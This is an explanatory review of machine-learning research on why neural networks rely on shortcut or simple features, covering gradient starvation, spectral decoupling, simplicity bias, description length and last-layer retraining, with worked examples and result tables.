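*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a common feature can slow the learning of a rarer one. In the paper's setting, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction c of those examples also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class.

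One analysis of gradient starvation considers a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class, and that the network's initial response to the rare feature is at most c times its response to the common one. If training stops as soon as the logit reaches L on every example of the class, the logit for an input containing only the rare feature is provably at most cL. For training that stops at 99.99% confidence, L is about 9.2. The network then gives the correct class a probability of at most 72% on an input with only the rare feature if c = 0.1, and at most 52% if c = 0.01, which is hardly better than guessing.

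A rare feature gets fewer updates, but that alone would not leave it so far behind. Suppose instead that a tenth of the examples contained only the rare feature and the rest only the common one. When a linear classifier trained from zero reached a logit of 9.2 for the common feature, its logit for an equally large rare feature would be about 7.0, a probability of 99.9%. The deficit in the theorem is much larger because the rare feature always appears with the common one, which has already raised the margin. Longer training would not fix this in a linear classifier. The common feature alone can give every example of the class a margin of 1, so the max-margin rule gives the rare feature no weight.

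Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. The network classified every altered test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They conclude that brightness starved features such as whiskers because it was present in every image and they were less frequent. But brightness is a simple feature that covers the whole image, so its simplicity or availability could also explain the result.

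### Feature strength and response

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea in a way that applies to any training set. The paper linearises the network, treating its logits as a linear function of its weights. This is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training.

The definition starts from a matrix with one row per training example. Each row lists how fast that example's logit would change with each weight, multiplied by the example's label. A singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, splits this matrix into perpendicular patterns, from which they define four quantities:

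- Feature j is the jth column of V, a direction in the space of weights.
- Its strength, sⱼ, is the jth singular value.
- The jth column of U gives the amount of the feature in each example.
- The network's response to the feature, zⱼ, is the sum of the training margins, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

The loss is the log-loss plus weight decay, so it has a finite minimum. Feature i starves feature j if increasing sᵢ² lowers zⱼ at that minimum.

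Features in this sense may differ from the ones a person would name. In the data set x = y(a, b), every row of a linear classifier's matrix is (a, b), so the decomposition finds a single feature that combines both coordinates. The fall in b/(a² + b²) therefore isn't starvation under the definition, although the same shrinking factor slows the learning of the second weight.

Their Theorem 2 concerns a linearised network with two features, the first stronger than the second. It assumes that

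U = ( √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ),

where the semicolon separates the two rows and δ is small and positive. The first example then consists almost entirely of the first feature. The second consists mainly of the second feature, with a small amount of the first. Under these conditions, making the first feature stronger lowers the response to the second. The first feature raises the margin of the second example, which is the main source of training signal for the second feature.

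The proof keeps only first-order terms in δ and simplifies the training equations by assuming weak weight decay. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, and the effect shrinks to zero as δ does.

Pezeshki and colleagues also simulated two examples with much stronger coupling, setting √(1 − δ²) to 0.8 and δ to 0.6. When they raised s₁ from 2 to 6 with s₂ fixed at 2, the response to the second feature fell, as predicted. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, for instance, it fell from 0.53 to 0.36, while the response to the first feature rose from 3.7 to 6.2.

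### A small shift that removes an axis

The same researchers trained a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in the plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, with a gap of 0.1. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Its boundary ran very close to the training points, though its training loss was almost zero.

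Longer training did not bring the curve back. Neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser or a different architecture.

Gradient starvation would explain the change by the margins that the horizontal coordinate could produce. Before the shift, it left some points with low margins, and gradients from these points kept training the network to use the vertical coordinate. After the shift, the horizontal coordinate could raise every margin, so the gradients for learning the vertical coordinate shrank. But the shift also made a simpler rule sufficient, so a general preference for simple functions would explain the same outcome.

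The narrow gap is consistent with the max-margin results. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that those results concern the margin in the network's internal representation. A network can have a large margin there while its boundary lies close to the data in the input space.

### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit. The loss for one example becomes

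log(1 + exp(−margin)) + (λ/2) f(x)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, a network can lower the loss on a poorly fitted example in two ways. It can rely more heavily on a feature it already uses, or it can learn a new one. The first option also enlarges the logits of examples that it already fits well, and the penalty makes this costly.

In a linearised network that can set every training margin independently, the effect is exact. At the minimum, each example's margin m satisfies

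1/(1 + exp(m)) = λm.

The equation contains no feature strengths and no other examples, so one feature can no longer starve another. In the simulation with two examples and λ = 0.1, both examples have a margin of 1.63, and the two features have responses of 2.29 and 0.33, whatever the value of s₁. The second response is slightly smaller than the 0.36 under weight decay, but it is 14% of the first response instead of 6%.

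Pezeshki and colleagues compared the penalty with the ordinary log-loss on several image tasks, averaging the results of ten runs. For the CIFAR photographs, they also tested the networks on images with small changes designed to cause errors.

| Test | Log-loss | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 69.2% | 70.5% |
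| CIFAR-100, perturbed images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

The coloured digits show most clearly what the penalty changes. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Spectral decoupling came within five points of the 73.0% accuracy reached by a network trained on uncoloured digits.

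The penalised network still learned to use colour. On images showing only the reversed colour, without the digit, both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was much less confident than the ordinary one, which was almost certain of its wrong answers. In the penalised network, the digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when the digit was present.

Shape predicted the training labels less well than colour did, so this result is not a pure case of a network recovering a neglected feature that was just as good. The penalised network's training accuracy was only 70.0%, below what colour alone would have given. The researchers also chose the settings using the test distribution, which a developer normally cannot do. They present the experiment as a test of how far the penalty can control what a network learns. They found that the best time to switch on the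 penalty, step 450, was also when ordinary overfitting began, so a developer might be able to find it without the test data.

The CelebA result needs similar caution. It comes from a variant that penalises the logit's distance from a target value, with a separate target and penalty strength for each class. The researchers tuned all four settings for worst-group accuracy. The baseline was also weak. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both the baseline and the penalty method, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 points instead of 43.

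### Whether starvation or margins explain the penalty

Puli and colleagues accept that spectral decoupling works but dispute the explanation for it. Their counterexample is the noisy linear task with a shortcut of size 10 and a stable feature of size 1. Theorem 2 assumes that U is close to the identity matrix, which implies that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product far below 1. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product of 100 + 1 plus a noise term that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the inner product exceeds 101 for about half of these pairs.

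Spectral decoupling works on this task even though the theorem does not apply. In Puli and colleagues' account, it works because it encourages equal margins, which only the stable feature can provide here.

Their explanation of the penalty is the better one for this task. The exact decoupling result also fails here, because a classifier with 300 weights cannot set 1,000 margins independently. But their argument does not rule out starvation in ordinary training on these data. Early in training, the shortcut raises the margins of about 90% of the examples, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(margin)) then reduces those examples' contribution to the weight on the stable feature.

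The two explanations also overlap. Where the decoupling result holds, every example has the same equation for its margin, so all the margins are equal. But in a network with that much freedom, more than one rule can produce equal margins, so neither theory is enough to establish why the penalty helps large image networks.

### A preference that remains when margins are controlled

Lim, Kim and Moon offer a third explanation in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. Lim and colleagues treat the kernel's eigenfunctions, the functions of the input that it only rescales, as the network's features. Under a squared-error loss, (f(x) − y)², a very wide network learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster.

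They analyse a linear network, whose kernel is the inner product of the two inputs, on data that form clusters. In most examples the shortcut matches the label, so the clusters of these examples are the largest. Let a cluster contain a fraction π of the data and have its centre at a distance r from the origin, and let v be the average variance within clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the feature that points towards this cluster has the eigenvalue

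v + πr².

After training with the squared-error loss, the size of its weight is

πr/(v + πr²).

The network therefore learns the feature from a larger cluster sooner and, if there is any variance, gives it more weight at the end of training. For example, with r = 1, the features from a cluster containing 45% of the data and one containing 5% have final weights of 0.31 and 0.05 if v = 1, and 0.98 and 0.83 if v = 0.01. With no variance, the weights are equal. The preference that remains after training thus depends on the clusters' spread as well as their sizes.

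Lim and colleagues then add spectral decoupling to the log-loss. They prove that as the penalty grows without limit, the ratios between the weights approach those under the squared-error loss. The larger clusters keep their advantage, so the researchers conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

A very strong penalty keeps every logit close to zero, so the factor 1/(1 + exp(margin)) stays close to 0.5 and all examples have nearly equal influence on training. The network still favours the shortcut, because the larger clusters contribute more examples to the average. Starvation therefore cannot be the only cause of this preference, at least in this model.

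This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, because in their task the stable feature gives every example exactly the same margin. When clusters have some variance, no linear rule can do this, and the best compromise depends mostly on the most common examples. Equal margins therefore reliably indicate the stable feature only if that feature can produce them.

The experiments with nonlinear networks give less support to the third explanation. On four artificial clusters, a small network trained with a strong penalty did learn a boundary that matched the one learned with the squared-error loss. Lim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and compared its test predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels". On Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut labels for about 83% of the images and the true labels for about 82%. On CelebA,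 the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The figures were about the same whether the network was trained with the log-loss, the squared-error loss or spectral decoupling.

These gaps are very small, and the researchers chose each group's shortcut label based on the answer the trained networks gave most often, so the labels were bound to agree with the networks' predictions to some extent. For Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water, so it differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. The researchers used a penalty strength of 0.1 in all these tests, far from the infinite penalty in their proof. Overall match rates can hide a change in a small group, so these results are compatible with the worst-group gains that Puli and colleagues obtained by tuning the penalty for each class.

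## Whether the loss, the network or the data is responsible, and when the preference helps

Networks can prefer shortcuts or simple features under losses other than the log-loss. Lim and colleagues derived such a preference under squared error, and Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for the hinge loss. The choice of loss still has an effect, which can be seen by training a linear classifier on the same data under each of these losses.

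### Three losses on the same data

Suppose x = y(3, 1) and training starts from zero with very small steps. The hinge loss, the squared error and the log-loss all depend only on the margin, since the squared error (f(x) − y)² equals (1 − margin)², so every step is a multiple of (3, 1). The weights stop at (0.3, 0.1), where the margin is 1, under the hinge loss and the squared error, but keep growing in the same direction forever under the log-loss. In all three cases, the first feature supplies 90% of the margin.

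The losses differ when some examples contradict a shortcut, as in the earlier example of statistical skew, where the reliable feature always equals y and the shortcut equals y in 95% of examples. The table gives the weights after training from zero, where training time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Loss | Reliable feature, time 50 | Shortcut, time 50 | Reliable feature, time 1 million | Shortcut, time 1 million |
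|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 3.0 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error | 1.0 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0 |

The hinge loss and the squared error stop raising the majority's margins once they reach 1, so the exceptions can cancel the weight on the shortcut. Under the log-loss, the shortcut still has half the weight of the reliable feature at time 50. In this example, the log-loss is responsible for the lasting reliance on the shortcut.

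Results from image networks are less clear. Lim and colleagues saw little difference between log-loss and squared error, but Puli and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by changing the loss. The loss can therefore affect how much a network relies on a shortcut, but the preference does not depend on one particular loss.

### Networks that favour simple functions before training

If networks favour simple functions before any training, the loss cannot be the only source of the preference. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions from inputs to outputs. They drew the weights at random up to ten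 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸) = 1/(88.7r),

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, the formula implies that their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can check only the upper part of that range.

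To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives strings with many repeated patterns a low score. All the common functions had low scores. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound does not prove that a network is biased, only that complex functions cannot be the common ones if it is. The researchers also let randomly weighted convolutional networks label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and again the more probable labellings were simpler.

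### How strong the preference has to be

These counts do not show that the bias causes trained networks to generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They used a ten-layer network with tanh activations, whose preference for simple functions weakens as the random initial weights grow. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every training label, then tested them on the other 64.

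Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors than those with the stronger bias when the target function was simple. Both kinds performed poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels did no better than guessing.

The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards, as the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It failed because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if the probability of each falls like 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

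2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

When α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found for the strongly biased network. If α were 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as those of complexity 50.

The researchers then used Bayes' rule to predict training results. They ruled out every function that gets a training label wrong and kept the original relative probabilities of the rest. The predictions matched the main pattern in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. In this account, the loss matters only because it makes the network fit the labels. Mingard and colleagues report broadly the same behaviour with other losses, and a separate check with squared error also agreed with the Bayesian calculation.

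However, they recorded each function when the network first labelled all the training data correctly, so their results provide little evidence about the long phase afterwards, when the log-loss pushes the weights towards a large margin. The size of the initial weights can also affect the course of training, so varying it does not perfectly isolate the initial bias. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and deeper networks again led to worse generalisation.

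### Which parts of a network produce the preference

The tanh experiments suggest that the preference comes from particular design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs by giving each random weights and computing its output on a grid of points. With two inputs, the result is a greyscale image, which they split into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. For example, a function with strength 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 scores 1.9, and swapping the strengths raises the score to 9.1. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave similar results.

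Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, had low complexity at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the network became deeper or its weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for all activations. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer didn't affect it.

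Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data, even without gradient descent. Teney and colleagues later found that this still held when they replaced the log-loss with squared error, but not when they replaced the network with one designed to have no preference among frequencies. This is good evidence that generalisation in these experiments depended on the network rather than the loss, but the test did not involve competing features.

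Another of their experiments changed the network but kept the training data the same. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the network had to predict a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant, which changes the preferred complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks. With a small constant, the networks relied on the colour. As the constant increased, accuracy on the digit rose to a peak and then fell. The design of the network therefore helped determine which feature it used.

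### What the loss does not reward

The loss is still partly responsible for the neglect of redundant features, because a second feature can lower it only by improving the margins. If one feature already gives every example a margin of 5, a second can reduce the log-loss by at most 0.007. It cannot reduce the hinge loss, which is already zero, and squared error penalises margins above 1.

None of these losses rewards a network for having a second way to reach the same answer. A second way would help only on inputs where the first feature fails, and the training data may contain no such inputs. The loss therefore allows the network to neglect one feature, but the network, the optimiser and the scale of the features largely determine which feature is neglected.

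The data determine how much there is to gain, since a second feature helps most on examples that the first gets wrong.

### Whether simplicity needs its own justification

Without any preference among the functions that fit the data, a network as flexible as these would do no better than chance on new inputs. That is the basic case for regarding the preference for simplicity as a strength. Valle Pérez and colleagues turned it into a guarantee. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights give the correct label to all m training examples. Suppose that training selects functions that fit the data in proportion to their initial probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new examples then satisfies

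−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

With m = 1,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a P(U) of e⁻¹⁰⁰, chosen for illustration, the error is at most 10.5%. If the labels were coin flips and the network gave each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings the same probability, the bound would be 51%, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the network's preference matches the task.

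This dependence is central to a philosophical objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and classical learning theory justifies one version of it. In that version, a whole class of classifiers counts as simple if it has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels. For such a class, theorems guarantee a small gap between training error and error on new examples, whatever distribution the examples come from. Large networks can fit random labels, so these theorems do not explain the networks' success.

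According to newer explanations, training selects a simple function from a very flexible class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this kind of simplicity is different from the low capacity of a class. A small class of complicated functions still has low capacity, so the classical guarantee applies to it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but as a class their capacity is infinite. The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, because a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

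They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation in the way the classical theorems do for classes of functions. Bounds like the one above don't fill this gap, because they are strong only when the data suit the chosen prior. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to support the assumption:

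- The world itself may be simple. They find this unhelpful, because using the success of networks as evidence for a simple world does not explain that success.
- People may create simple patterns when they collect and organise data.
- Simplicity may be a good assumption only in particular domains, such as photographs. This is easier to defend, but it gives up the idea of a general principle.

The experiments of Mingard and colleagues still show that a stronger preference for simplicity helps when the target is simple. The objection is that we need a reason why real tasks should be simple in the sense that ReLU networks favour. Even a good reason would not justify shortcuts, because these guarantees also cover only the training distribution, where a shortcut works.

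### Tasks that suit a different preference

The third option fits the evidence best. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation function that generalised best on each task. They represented it as a curve of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve results on held-out data. Each round used new initial weights and data splits so that the curve would not suit only one network.

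On four standard image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. Searches that started from ReLU ended near GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. ReLU's preference for simplicity therefore seems to suit image classification, at least by the usual measure, accuracy on images similar to the training data.

The researchers then had the networks predict the class as a number, using squared error. Accuracy fell, and the learned curves now helped considerably by letting the networks represent more complex functions. Although the images were the same, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the output changed too. On a number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8 whatever the digits look like, so the function has to change more abruptly.

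Learned activation functions also helped on 16 tabular data sets, where ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. The learned functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and ReLU did quite well on those where simple functions worked best. Teney and colleagues also report that different learned activation functions can steer a network towards different features of an image when shortcuts are present.

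*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a trivial solution scores well on a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades, it probably relies on superficial features of the data. The paper proposes training a small network as a test. If the small network succeeds at the task, the data may contain a shortcut. The test can raise false alarms, since some simple features are reliable.

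### Simplicity as description length

Whether a preference for simplicity helps may also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the minimum description length principle, in which a sender transmits the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule p, which takes L(p) bits, and then uses it to encode the labels. Each label takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits, which is its log-loss in bits.

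The true probabilities would also need some number of bits per label, because of any randomness in the labels. This cost is the same for every rule, so it does not affect the choice. Let D(p) be the average number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the true probabilities. The best rule then minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

or model cost plus N times excess data cost. Ordinary training does not include L(p) in the loss. Marty and colleagues propose that networks nevertheless behave roughly as if they minimised this sum.

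Suppose a simple rule s has a lower model cost than a complex rule c but a higher data cost. The complex rule is better when

L(c) + N × D(c) < L(s) + N × D(s).

Rearranging gives the crossover size:

N > (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c)).

In an invented example, a shortcut rule takes 200 bits to describe and 0.30 extra bits per label. A reliable rule takes 2,000 bits and 0.05 extra bits per label. A third rule, which uses complex cues specific to the places where the data were collected, takes 20,000 bits and no extra bits per label. The reliable rule needs fewer bits in total than the shortcut beyond 1,800/0.25 = 7,200 examples, and the third rule needs fewer than the reliable one beyond 18,000/0.05 = 360,000.

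| Examples | Shortcut | Reliable rule | Complex cues | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 20,000 | Shortcut |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 20,000 | Shortcut and reliable rule tie |
| 100,000 | 30,200 | 7,000 | 20,000 | Reliable rule |
| 360,000 | 108,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Reliable rule and complex cues tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 | Complex cues |

With few examples, the preference for simplicity favours the shortcut. Between 7,200 and 360,000 examples, it favours the reliable rule, because the complex cues save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. Above 360,000 examples, the complex cues save more bits than their description takes, so the preference favours them, even if they would be useless in a new place.

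If the shortcut and the reliable rule predict the training labels equally well, D(s) − D(c) is zero and the simpler rule is preferred at every sample size.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on the task of telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image came from one of two simulated environments. In the first, images labelled 5–9 were red and those labelled 0–4 were green, and in the second the colours were reversed. The researchers trained small fully connected networks with the log-loss on training sets of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on most.

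In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while the digit's shape determined all of them. Encoding the labels from colour therefore took 0.81 more bits per label than encoding them from shape. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger.

In the other experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Each image had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, drawn from 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label exactly from the colour. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate training sizes and switched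 to the watermark at larger ones. A rule that depends on the watermark would fail in a third environment with new patterns.

The switching points moved as the formula predicts. The networks switched to shape earlier when the colour was less reliable, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from the watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted switches were abrupt, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the crossover.

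To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time with growing amounts of data, then added up the extra loss the networks incurred before learning the feature. A feature is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory can therefore predict which of several competing features a network will rely on, but it does not explain why a network learns colour faster than shape. Another limitation is that the candidate rules used separate sets of features, whereas real features often overlap and only partly predict the label.

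The second switch would be hard for a developer to notice. It raises accuracy on held-out images from the same environments, so a developer using ordinary validation would choose the network that relies on watermarks. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network using the reliable rule, but a developer would need to know where the switch occurs.

They also suggest that pretraining can shorten the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned part of what those rules require. In the invented example, shortening the reliable rule's description from 2,000 to 500 bits would lower the first crossover from 7,200 examples to 1,200. If pretraining also shortened the descriptions of the complex cues, the second crossover could come earlier. Their experiments used only networks trained from scratch, so they tested neither effect.

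## Wrong predictions when features that agreed in training come apart

A network that relies on the watermark can pass ordinary validation but fail on an input where features that agreed in training indicate different classes. It then predicts based on the watermark, whatever the other features indicate.

The prediction can also be very confident. For the data set x = y(3, 1), gradient descent from zero produces weights k(0.3, 0.1), where k is the margin on every training example. On the input (−3, 1), the first feature contributes −0.9k to the logit and the second contributes 0.1k, so the logit is −0.8k. The classifier gives the label −1 a probability of 98.2% when the training margin is 5 and 99.97% when it is 10. Longer training increases the margin, so it makes the classifier more confident on this input even though the training data contain no evidence about its label.

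Whether −1 is wrong depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If the second feature corresponds to the bird's body and the first to the background, −1 is wrong, but the training data doesn't determine which feature is which.

Shah and colleagues' shuffling test examined only the output, so it couldn't show whether their networks had lost the information about the slabs or kept it but gave it no weight in the last layer. If a network still represents the ignored feature, a developer may only need to adjust its last layer. Otherwise the network has to learn the feature.

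### What a last layer can recover

In a typical deep classifier, the layers before the last one turn the input into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these numbers.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal +1 or −1. One network represents both features and has last-layer weights (4, 0). Another represents only x₁, with a weight of 4. Both compute 4x₁, so shuffling x₂ doesn't change either network's output. But changing the zero weight would make the first network use x₂, while the second can't use x₂ however its last layer is changed.

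A representation can also contain a feature in a form that a linear last layer cannot fully recover. If the representation is the single number 3x₁ + x₂, its possible values are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and each corresponds to one pair of feature values. But x₂ is +1, −1, +1 and −1 for these four values, respectively. A linear last layer can place only one threshold on the number, so it predicts x₂ correctly for at most three of them.

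To find out whether a network's representation contains a feature, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier to predict the feature from the representation. They call this decoding.

### Birds without their backgrounds

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained four copies of ResNet-50. They trained three on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and the fourth on birds against plain grey. They tested all four on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

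| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any exceptions misclassified most of the images in its worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a complete image were close to the sum of the logits for its background and its bird. The network had therefore learned to use both, and a strong signal from the background could outweigh the signal from the bird, much as the first feature outweighs the second in the linear example.

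The network in the last row of the table never had an opportunity to learn that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy still fell by 20 points when backgrounds appeared. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently disrupt a classifier that has learned no shortcut, so low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the background.

All four networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have had good features for birds before training on Waterbirds. The result therefore shows that training on a shortcut did not destroy these features, but leaves open whether such training would have created them.

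### Digits above harder images

To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used the two-part images of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half showed a 7 or a 9 in one data set, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. The bottom half always determined the label, while the digit at the top matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

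When the top digit matched the label in every training image, ResNet-20 relied on that digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, as expected from the earlier experiments. The researchers then decoded the bottom half from the network's last convolutional layer, using a small set of images in which the two halves were independent. Decoding worked well when the bottom half showed 7s and 9s or clothing, although the network's own answers had not depended on it. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, decoding was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone, even for cars and trucks.

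Blacking out the top half would have been a less reliable test. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that still relies on the top half may treat a black top half as evidence for the class paired with 1.

Kirichenko and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, and three differences between the experiments could explain why. First, Shah and colleagues tested the network's output, while Kirichenko and colleagues decoded features from its representation, and the output can be invariant to a feature that the representation contains. Second, Shah and colleagues used only images whose two halves agreed. If the halves disagree in even 1% of images, the simple feature leaves some loss that the complex feature can remove. Third, the complex features differed in difficulty. Kirichenko and colleagues had the least success decoding the bottom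 half when the digit always agreed with it and it showed a car or a truck, the most complex of their three pairs of classes.

Retraining the last layer may also work poorly for the slab networks. In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, every hidden unit's weight on the 3-slab is smaller than its weight on the linear coordinate by a factor of about √d, so the slab affects the representation only weakly. In Du's networks, retraining the last layer recovered part of the neglected information, but far from all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that Hermann and Lampinen also constructed data on which networks failed to represent some predictive features.

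Successfully decoding a feature is only limited evidence that a network has learned it, because even random layers let some information through. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with an additional baseline and concluded that the networks had learned a non-trivial representation of the complex feature.

### Retraining the last layer

These findings suggest a repair that takes little computation, which the researchers call deep feature reweighting. A developer first trains a network in the ordinary way on all the data, then discards its last layer. The developer keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.

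In their main experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues took the small set from the validation data, keeping every example of the rarest group and an equal number from each of the others. They trained the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. They also penalized the sum of absolute weights, which tends to remove unneeded features, and tuned only the strength of this penalty.

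The table below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column shows results for Group DRO, a method that focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. MultiNLI is the inference task on which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT. The shortcut here is the presence of words such as "no" and "never", which often accompany contradictions.

| Data | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
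|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

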